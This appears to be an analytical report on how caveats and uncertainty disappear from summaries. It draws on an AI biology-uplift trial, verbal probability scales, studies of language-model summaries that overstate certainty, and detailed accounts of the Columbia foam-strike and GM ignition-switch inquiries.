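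Suppose the tester in the invented company is 90% sure that the safeguard fails because of a filter that screens users' requests. An engineer repairs the filter and is 80% sure that the repair works, provided the filter was the cause. The team lead writes, "Cause found, filter repaired." That fairly summarizes what the tester and engineer believe, but the vice president cannot tell from it that the chance they have fixed the safeguard is only 72% (0.9 × 0.8).

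Details that show how uncertain a finding is are easy to drop from a summary. An error range takes up space and seems to add little to the number it surrounds. British unemployment fell by an estimated 119,000 between early 2018 and early 2019, give or take 96,000, but news reports usually give only the single figure, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020). Failed runs can look like testing mistakes, especially if a later run succeeded, and test conditions mean little to a reader who wasn't there. Dissent vanishes when colleagues settle on wording they can all sign, and "we could not rule out" can sound like a formality. Later inquiries examined such losses in a Boeing slide about the foam that struck the space shuttle Columbia, and in the published version of a US intelligence estimate on Iraq, which left out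 many of the original's caveats.

### A trial that supports two opposite summaries

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so, and five without it.

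Because so few people finished, the researchers also built a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They had not planned this analysis in advance. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio | 95% range or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
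| The same outcome, estimated by the model | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A "typical" task, predicted by the model | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = .059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = .025 |

Two managers, each limited to one line, could use real figures from the same 153 people and report different conclusions. One could write, "AI did not help novices with virus work; 5% finished with it and 7% without." The other could write, "AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a virus laboratory task."

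The first summary leaves out how little the trial could detect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The summary also omits signs that AI helped along the way. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

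The summary also leaves out the test conditions. The models dated from mid-2025, the participants had four hours of training in using them, and the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

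The second summary leaves out the main result, that the AI group did slightly worse, and the range, which runs from 26% less success to more than two and a half times as much. Under the model, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps with a typical task and about a one in seven chance that it does not.

Somebody who wants to show that a product is safe will prefer the summary with the lower estimate of risk, and somebody who wants tighter safeguards will prefer the one with the higher estimate. A busy reader may also copy whichever number comes first, without intending to favor either side.

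Some of the uncertainty was lost within the paper itself. In the results section, Hong and colleagues wrote that the model's upper limit was "likely ruling out" effects greater than 2.62-fold, but in the discussion they wrote that it was "excluding" effects over 2.6. The discussion also explains that the trial was too small to detect a significant effect, which the abstract does not mention. Many people read only a paper's abstract, so they would get a firmer conclusion than the researchers reached.

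### What readers understand by "likely"

A writer who has no room for a range can use a word such as "likely" or "possible" instead. This preserves the uncertainty only if the reader understands the word the same way the writer does.

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, told a State Department official a few days later that he put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. The official was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The board members disagreed about whether an attack was likely, but the shared wording had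 hidden this even from them.

The phrase "serious possibility" did not become clearer with use. The CIA table *Def of Estimative Expressions* lists it under "No Consensus". Only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officers came within 10 points of their group's most common answer.

Kent tried to give each expression a fixed meaning. He and a colleague began with 11 levels of probability, decided that their evidence could not justify such fine distinctions, and settled on five:

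| Expression | Chance that it is true or will happen |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent wanted to reserve the unmodified word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to prepare for them anyway. "We could not rule out" serves the same purpose in a safety report, and a manager who cuts it as empty wording removes the reason to prepare. Kent admitted that the signal would also fail if analysts wearied readers with too many unimportant possibilities.

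The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes a table defining its terms for probability, such as "very likely". In studies by David Budescu and colleagues, readers' interpretations often differed from that table, and showing it to them helped only slightly. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers also took high probabilities to be lower than the IPCC meant and low ones to be higher. A reader could therefore underrate a danger the experts call "very likely" and overrate one they call "very unlikely".

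Definitions also vary between organizations. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC and 60–90% to NATO. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche forecasting in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some may have considered even a 10% chance of an avalanche high, which is sensible for a skier but confusing for anyone who expects "likely" to mean more than half. Safety testers who deal with rare catastrophes could easily come to use the word the same way.

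### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

People may leave out a range for fear of looking unsure or incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, one group read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers or global temperature. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

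Across all four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Readers of a real article on the BBC site saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, either alone, as an "estimated" figure, or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result from a survey experiment with 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics.

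These results suggest that uncertainty stated in numbers reduces trust less than vague caveats do. For example, "The safeguard failed in 3 of 10 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%" will probably reduce trust in the tester less than "there is some uncertainty about the failure rate". Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

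Readers may notice a range without taking in how wide it is. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not make people think the number was less certain, perhaps because they weren't told whether the range was large. A chief executive might treat "0.74 to 2.62" as a routine margin of error unless somebody explains that it covers both harm and benefit to the novices.

Earlier studies were less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in one on environmental risks, about a third of people thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40% did not think it was telling the truth. All of these readers were members of the public judging officials they had never met. A tester who reports to a vice president has more to lose than those officials, because the vice president will remember who brought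 her a number she could not use.

### Summaries written by language models

Employees increasingly use language models to shorten documents, which adds another step at which doubts can disappear. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, based on 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders then checked whether each text contained broad conclusions, defined as those that described whole groups without saying how many members they applied to, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action.

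One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model Llama 3.3 summarized the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts stated a broad conclusion, but 46% to 93% of their summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did, depending on the model and the instructions. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

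Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models with medical experts who had summarized the same 100 articles for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary was broad were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary. In the abstract, the researchers described the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to be broad, which overstates the gap because odds are not probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries had been broad, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 83% of the models' summaries were broad, which is less than twice the experts' share.

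The comparison covered only one kind of human summary, and press officers who want attention for a discovery might have done worse than the experts. Peters and Chin-Yee measured only how far each summary departed from its source, not whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions.

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on models released in 2026, but a related one covers some of them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how certain a text sounds, not how broad its claims are. They asked models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain. On a sample of 240 pairs of texts, its judgments agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did. When the task was to report a scientific finding as a newspaper would, the largest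 models they tested from each company gave these results:

| Model | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The tendency to overstate therefore persists in some newer models but not in all of them. GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as more certain, though it tended to overstate when paraphrasing radiology reports. Claude did well in 2025 but not on this task, which measured something different. Human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but this is only a rough comparison because the writers may have had other information and aims.

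Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output up to five times, much as a chain of managers might. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain than the original after one paraphrase, and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Telling the models to preserve certainty made overstatement and understatement about equally common, but the models still changed the certainty of around 40% of sentences.

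A model may also start from a summary that already omits the uncertainty. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, one model judged a paper's main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. A model given only the biology trial's abstract would not learn how small a chance the researchers had of detecting an effect.

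Models can do better when judging evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on studies of how microbes may cause cancer. Most of the models' ratings of the evidence's strength were within one level of the experts' consensus. But the models tended to point out the same limitations as one another, while different experts noticed different ones. A company that replaced several human reviewers with several models could lose an objection that only one of them would have raised.

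### Why leaders still need short conclusions

A chief executive with forty items to review cannot examine the evidence for each. If subordinates sent her all of it, she would have to summarize it herself, knowing less about the tests than they do. Organizations employ experts partly so that leaders can rely on their conclusions, which makes some uncertainty absorption necessary.

Numbers can also mislead. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organizations prefer words because precise figures could give an "illusion of rigor". Kent called the colleagues who resisted his table "poets". They thought a writer on uncertain matters could convey only a general sense, and that trying to do more gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss a carefully chosen expression, which Kent accepted but deplored. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise accepted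 that broad, simple statements can make science easier to understand.

These are good reasons to keep summaries short, but a short summary can still include the doubt that matters most for the decision. For the biology trial, the manager could write, "Too few novices finished to show whether AI helps, and the trial would probably have missed a doubling." That is only a few words longer than the two misleading versions, and it gives the chief executive a reason to ask for a larger trial before she relies on either answer.

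## The Columbia foam strike inquiry

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and breached the heat-resistant leading edge of the left wing. Engineers studying the possible damage during the flight knew that their method could not give a firm answer, but little of that doubt reached the managers in charge. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. Volume I of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) reproduces e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts from the 16-day flight, so readers can follow one warning almost hour by hour.

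### The foam strike and the team that studied it

Columbia launched on 16 January. The next morning, engineers reviewing the launch film saw a large object hit the wing. No camera showed the impact clearly, and one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. The group's chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, to get military images of the wing in orbit. Hale agreed to look into it.

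Senior managers were already less worried than the engineers. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, Bill Reeves of the contractor United Space Alliance met Ralph Roe, who headed the shuttle program's vehicle engineering office. Reeves then told the flight's engineering support staff that analysis of the debris strike could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

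The engineers analyzing the foam strike became part of an ad hoc group called the Debris Assessment Team, led by Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. NASA's procedures called for a formal "Tiger Team" when a strike fell outside earlier experience, but nobody gave the group that status. As a result, no shuttle manager was responsible for directing it, and its only instruction was to report by 24 January.

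### How the three requests for images died

After watching the video, Rocha thought the damage "could be pretty serious", he recalled in NOVA's *The Insider Who Knew* (2008). On Sunday 19 January he e-mailed an engineering manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer.

The Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, discussed the debris on Tuesday. Its chair, Linda Ham, said she didn't think there was much they could do about it, so it was "not really a factor during the flight". She wanted to know whether managers had been right to keep flying shuttles after foam hit a booster rocket in October. After rereading their reasoning, she wrote to her boss, Ron Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". If the reasoning was unsound, the next flight would have to wait, which could delay a section of the space station that NASA had promised to launch by 19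 February 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

Rocha's team met the same day, and every member wanted images. Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager with employees on the team, called Lambert Austin, a senior shuttle manager, to ask how to get them. Rocha e-mailed Paul Shack, a manager in his own engineering directorate, to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. He warned that without better images the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

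On Wednesday 22 January, five days after Page's request, Hale asked a military representative to start planning for images. Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and they said no, but she did not ask the team analyzing the strike. Within 90 minutes of Hale's request, NASA's liaison officer called off the military. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said that even if they saw something, they couldn't do anything about it. She was also concerned that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt experiments.

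This ended Page's request and White's. Later that morning Shack told Rocha that Roe's office was not asking for outside images. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering directorate instead of the flight's chain of command, so managers saw it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. His team took the cancellation as a final refusal. Ham was partly responding to the request from Kennedy, and she later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted images.

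NASA had two later chances to get images of the shuttle but never got any. On 23 January Barbara Conte of Mission Control offered to pursue the request, but Rocha declined because he thought the program's managers would have to agree. She raised it with the flight director Leroy Cain, who checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue". On 29 January the headquarters official William Readdy accepted a military offer of images, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had already concluded that the shuttle was safe.

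### The e-mail Rocha did not send

After reading Shack's message, Rocha drafted a message saying that refusing to seek images was wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and that severe damage to several tiles could present "potentially grave hazards". He cited NASA's safety posters, which read, "If it's not safe, say so." CBS News reported that he had addressed the draft to at least 14 NASA employees. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, and that after raising the matter with Shack he would defer to management's judgment.

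Rocha had told his own managers twice in writing that the damage could be horrible, but he held back his opinion that the managers above them were making a serious mistake. Other members of the team told the board that they feared ridicule from peers and managers if they questioned the mission's safety, much like the employees who told interviewers they feared becoming known as troublemakers. On 23 January the team considered adding a slide about the images to its briefing, then dropped the idea. A later NASA presentation described the team's dilemma as what to do when management says no to "a gravely urgent request". Rocha taught the case to NASA staff under the title *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011).

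### One finding in six versions

The analysis of the tiles that protect the shuttle's underside relied on Crater, a formula that uses the size, density and speed of debris to estimate how deeply it will penetrate a tile. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The team's larger estimate of the foam was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times as big. The board later put the ratio at 400. The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. He did not consult the more experienced team in California that had just handed over the work.

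Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would expose the aluminum frame to the heat of re-entry. The team set this result aside because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's dense lower layer. These corrections were reasonable for small debris, but nobody had checked them for a piece this size.

The leading edge received less attention. The team used a similar formula, tested with ice, which predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's possible paths, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not break through because it is lighter than ice. Some were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis.

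At 7 a.m. on 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some lined the hallway. The briefing took 40 minutes, and the presenters stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside the range of its test data. An hour later, McCormack summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides.

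| Version | Conclusion about the tiles | Missing from this version |
|---|---|---|
| Crater's result | Damage deeper than the tile | Tests on debris of this size |
| The team's judgment | Foam stops at the dense layer, so no burn-through | Evidence that this holds for large pieces |
| Boeing's slides | Tests indicate "conservatism"; the mismatch in size comes last | The team's wish for images |
| McCormack's oral summary | Perhaps significant damage, no sign of burn-through, "a lot of uncertainty" about the strike | The mismatch in size |
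| Ham's restatement | No burn-through, "more of a turnaround issue" | The uncertainty |
| Official minutes | None | The foam strike itself |

A "turnaround issue" is a problem to repair after landing. McCormack softened the finding less than the minutes alone would suggest, because he mentioned both possible damage and uncertainty. Most of the doubt he passed on disappeared when Ham restated his summary and he agreed. But the engineers made the first and largest change when they replaced an alarming result with their own judgment.

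Rocha noticed that another caveat had been lost. The team was still analyzing a possible strike near the landing gear door, but he wrote on 26 January that Ham had probably got the impression that all the work was finished. McCormack corrected this at the next day's meeting. By then the team had finished analyzing this last case and again predicted no burn-through.

### Tufte's reading of the Boeing slide

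Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, analyzed one of the slides, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board included his analysis in its report. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A hurried reader could take this to mean that the tiles had a margin of safety, but "conservatism" referred to the choice of models used to predict the damage. The slide had six levels of headings and bullets for only 11 short sentences, and the vital comparison, 1,920 cubic inches against 3, was at the bottom. "Significant" or "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that Tufte said ranged from barely detectable to fatal for everyone aboard. He suggested replacing "Conservatism" in the title with "Irrelevance of Two Models".

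The board thought a senior manager could easily read this slide without realizing that lives were at stake, and it criticized NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical reports. Tufte, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, notes that in 2005 a second review group reached the same view of slides. Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* reports his stronger claim that the presentation hid the engineers' ignorance and reassured officials that no rescue was needed.

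Design Observer (2003) objected that Tufte, known for analyzing the charts behind an earlier shuttle disaster, again wanted "to blame bad information design". The dates support this objection, since managers had judged the strike harmless a week before the briefing and Ham had stopped the request for images two days before it. McCormack also didn't show the slides to Ham's team. The slide was about tiles, while the fatal breach was in the leading edge, so even a clear version would have warned of the wrong damage.

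Even so, a clearer slide might have changed what McCormack told Ham, with eight days of the flight remaining. A title such as "Our model has never been tested on debris this large" would have been hard to leave out of a three-minute summary. Tufte blamed more than the software. He told NASA's risk analysts that failures of analysis on the ground accounted for about 1.3 of the shuttle program's two fatal accidents, and he later asked whether poor slides might be a sign of poor engineering.

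### Having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe

United Space Alliance told Madera that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need" for them. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. They needed images to assess how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad to get them. NASA normally required engineers to prove that a shuttle was safe to fly, but the board concluded that the agency had "inverted this burden of proof".

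A model used 640 times beyond its test data cannot prove the shuttle either safe or unsafe. Managers would therefore order images if engineers had to prove the shuttle safe, but carry on if engineers had to prove it unsafe. On 27 January an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed that the flight was safe. All said yes, although most of the structural engineers still wanted images and had given up trying to meet the "mandatory" standard.

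A manager who was fairly confident that the foam was harmless could still have wanted images. If she saw a 2% chance of a fatal hole and a 50% chance of rescuing the seven crew members if one was found, images would save 0.07 lives on average (0.02 × 0.5 × 7) but interrupt some experiments. They would be useless only if there was no danger or rescue was impossible, and Ham seems to have come close to believing both.

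Nobody had checked whether a rescue was possible. At the board's request, NASA later worked out that the crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February, and that by working around the clock it could have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, by 10 February without skipping necessary tests. The preparations would have had to go perfectly, and managers would have had to be certain of the damage before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight. Atlantis would also have faced the same danger from foam. Hale's five-day delay in calling the military may therefore have done as much harm as Ham's cancellation. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome.

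### What the managers knew and believed

None of the four states describes Ham throughout the flight. On 22 January she asked whether NASA could say that foam is too light to endanger a shuttle. Austin answered "NO" that afternoon and listed the leading edge among the most critical areas. Ham had therefore been told plainly about the general danger, but she did not reopen the question of images. Two days later she heard a softened account of this particular strike. She knew that somebody had asked for the images the team wanted but said she did not know who, which she could have found out with one telephone call.

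Rocha argued in person to Calvin Schomburg, the tile specialist whose opinion managers relied on most, that the wing could burn through on re-entry. Schomburg was not convinced, and replied that if the damage was that bad, nothing could be done. He was not an expert on the leading edge, and managers never asked how far his expertise extended. Readdy relied on the Mission Management Team's conclusion, so he received a softened version of the warning.

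On 23 January, the day before the team reported, the flight director Steve Stich also assured Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry", to prepare them for reporters' questions. The Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger* noted that his message did not reflect the misgivings of some of NASA's top experts. Stich's claim was false but probably sincere. The e-mails and transcripts that the board published from the flight do not show any manager telling others the shuttle was safe while believing it was doomed.

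This fits the view that managers asked few questions because they already believed foam was harmless. They had reason to believe it, since foam had been falling off the tank for almost 20 years and no shuttle had been lost to it in 112 flights. The engineers' own analysis also found no danger, and Rocha endorsed it. Robert Daugherty, a landing gear expert who spent the week simulating a landing on flat tires, told the Los Angeles Times (*NASA Worker Says E-Mails Misinterpreted*) that he had still believed "everything was going to be perfectly fine".

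But most of those 112 flights gave little evidence about a piece this large. Schomburg recalled only two or three hits of similar size, each of which had gouged a few tiles. If such strikes destroyed a shuttle half the time, three in a row would still do no fatal damage one time in eight. Ham had called the official reasoning for flying with the foam problem "lousy", but she applied her doubts mainly to the next launch. The board found that managers welcomed Schomburg's opinion and "sought no others", which is comfort-seeking. The managers' belief explains why they didn't ask anyone else, and it went unchallenged as a result.

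The board did not think that replacing these managers would solve NASA's problems. Safety staff attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings but said almost nothing. They depended on the shuttle program for funding, even though the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger had intended headquarters to be responsible for safety work.

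## The General Motors ignition switch inquiry

General Motors (GM), the largest US carmaker, received warnings about a faulty ignition switch for more than a decade before it recalled the first cars in February 2014. The warnings were scattered among engineers, crash investigators and lawyers who rarely compared them, whereas the warnings about Columbia's wing concerned one event and passed up one hierarchy within days.

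GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) traces the switch through the committees that considered it. The U.S. Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015), filed when GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and prosecutors deferred criminal charges, includes a long statement of facts that GM admitted were true.

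### A key that turned too easily

A spring and plunger inside the switch hold the key in the "run" position. GM's specification called for a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimeters to move the key to "accessory". A 750-gram weight hanging 2 centimeters from the center of the lock exerts about that much. The switches in the Saturn Ion, launched in 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt, launched in 2004, turned more easily. A knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine of a moving car, along with the power steering and power brakes. Moving the key out of "run" also cut power to the module that fires the airbags, so they might not inflate in a crash.

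GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from opening. Bloomberg (2015) put the deaths linked to the switch at at least 124. By then GM had set up a compensation fund, which the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran independently. He described its terms at a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). The fund covered deaths and injuries caused by the switch, including those of pedestrians and people in other cars, even if the driver had been speeding or drunk. People who had settled with GM before they learned about the switch could also apply.

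### How "customer convenience" worked as a filter

The ignition switch failed its supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002. The supplier told the GM engineer responsible for it that a repair could cause delays, extra cost and trouble with other components. He replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. Customers and GM test drivers soon reported stalls. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a Cobalt that stalled on the company's test track in 2004 when the driver's knee grazed the key fob.

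GM engineers regarded these stalls as a "customer convenience" problem, according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. The label determined who would hear about them. If staff suspected a safety defect, the company's product investigators were supposed to examine it and pass it through a series of committees to three vice presidents, who could order a recall. Convenience problems went instead to engineers who weighed the price of a repair against its benefits.

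In March 2005 the engineers closed their first inquiry because no repair had "an acceptable business case". They had offered a committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. One manager working on the Cobalt objected that losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem, so cost should not matter, but his colleagues disagreed.

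According to a GM press release carried by Automotive World, chief executive Mary Barra said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. Yet the engineers had turned down repairs partly because of cost. These statements can both be true because the defect had been labeled as something other than a safety problem before anyone considered the price of fixing it.

A label can therefore stop a warning even when nobody softens it. The engineers' reports described the stalls accurately but went to people who did not decide on recalls. When the product investigators raised the switch at the first stage of the recall process in the summer of 2005, the reviewers again decided that it was not a safety concern. None of them seems to have realized that the airbags lost power too, although some GM employees had understood the connection since 2001. Later committees could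 then treat the untested assumption that the switch was not a safety issue as a finding.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, agreed with GM's engineers that stalls were not necessarily safety defects. But a federal court had ruled against GM in 1976 over a fault that made cars stop running, and stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014). In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for a separate fault and accepted that loss of power steering alone was a safety defect. The faulty ignition switch also cut power steering, along with causing other failures, but GM did not recall cars for that fault at the time.

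The wording of a notice to dealers also hid the problem. In February 2005 GM told them that the Cobalt could "stall" and that customers should take unneeded items off their key rings. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that a draft of the formal bulletin issued that December also used the word, but the senior manager of product investigations had the word removed to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched GM's database for "stall" would miss the bulletin, which offered an insert to make the key harder to knock out of position. Only about 430 customers received one between 2005 and 2014.

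### Who knew which part

| People | What they knew | What they had not worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers handling the stalls, 2004–05 | The key turned too easily and cut the power | The airbags lost power too |
| GM's airbag specialist, from 2007 | The ignition was off or in "accessory" in many crashes where airbags failed | Why the switch had moved |
| GM lawyers defending crash claims, by early 2011 | An "anomaly" in the switch was involved | The weak torque was the cause |
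| A Wisconsin police officer and Indiana University researchers, 2007 | A switch in "accessory" had kept the airbags from opening in one fatal crash | How many other crashes had the same cause |

GM already had most of the evidence about the switch on file, whereas NASA managers had refused the photographs that might have shown the damage to Columbia. The Indiana University report even cited GM's bulletin about the switch, but GM's lawyers and investigators did not use the report until 2012.

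The engineer who had approved the switch made the evidence harder to piece together. In April 2006 he authorized a stronger version for new cars but, against GM's normal practice, kept the old part number. Investigators could see that newer Cobalts did not have the same airbag failures, but their records showed an identical switch. When one of them asked him in early 2012 about changes that might explain the difference, he denied there were any. In April 2013 a lawyer suing GM over a death in Georgia showed him x-ray photographs of the two versions, and he still denied knowing of a change. The next day he took two switches apart and saw that one had a longer plunger.

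At least two people had encountered both halves of the problem, so scattered knowledge does not explain everything. The senior manager of product investigations and GM's safety attorney had both approved a press statement in June 2005 about keys turning by accident. Both also attended a meeting in July 2011 at which the airbag specialist showed photographs of serious crashes and pointed out that the ignition had often been off or in "accessory". Nobody at GM had yet traced the airbag failures to the switch's weak torque. GM had called the stalls harmless for six years, so the two men may not have thought of them when they saw a fatal crash.

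GM's lawyers had been seeing claims connected with the switch since early 2006, according to ACC Docket, a journal for company lawyers. In the case of a 25-year-old nursing student killed in Tennessee, an engineer told the legal staff that the airbags had failed because the ignition was off. GM risked punitive damages and settled three months later. Settling a claim does not protect other drivers, and Senator Claire McCaskill accused the legal department of playing "whack-a-mole" with individual lawsuits.

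But a lawyer had arranged the July 2011 meeting, out of concern that product investigators were neglecting the airbag failures. The legal staff warned the engineers but, according to Valukas, did not tell Michael Millikin, GM's general counsel. When a newly hired lawyer asked in July 2012 why GM had not recalled the Cobalt, colleagues said the engineers were still looking for a solution. The new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

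### Twenty months from diagnosis to recall

In spring 2012 GM engineers visited a salvage yard and noticed how easily an old Cobalt's key turned. They bought fish-weighing scales from a bait shop to measure the force. One of them found the 2005 bulletin, and the next day he told his boss that the switch was probably causing the airbag failures. The boss told the senior investigations manager and the safety attorney the same day. No one in this chain softened the warning or held it back. Better equipment confirmed the weak torque in May.

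The law required GM to tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect affected safety. Instead, staff met outside the formal recall process for about 18 months while they worked on a repair, a supply of parts and an explanation of why later cars were unaffected. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit some trees and the airbag did not open. That December, the manager in charge of the recall process warned against announcing a defect that GM could not yet fix. The lack of a repair was a real difficulty, but owners who knew about the switch could have emptied their key rings or driven another car.

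GM meanwhile assured NHTSA that it dealt with defects quickly. In November 2013 it presented figures showing that decisions in 2012 took an average of 13 days after a problem entered the recall process. The ignition switch had entered the process two days before the presentation, after about 804 days of investigation. Because the average left out the time before a fault entered the process, staff could hide delays and make GM look faster by keeping a fault out of the process.

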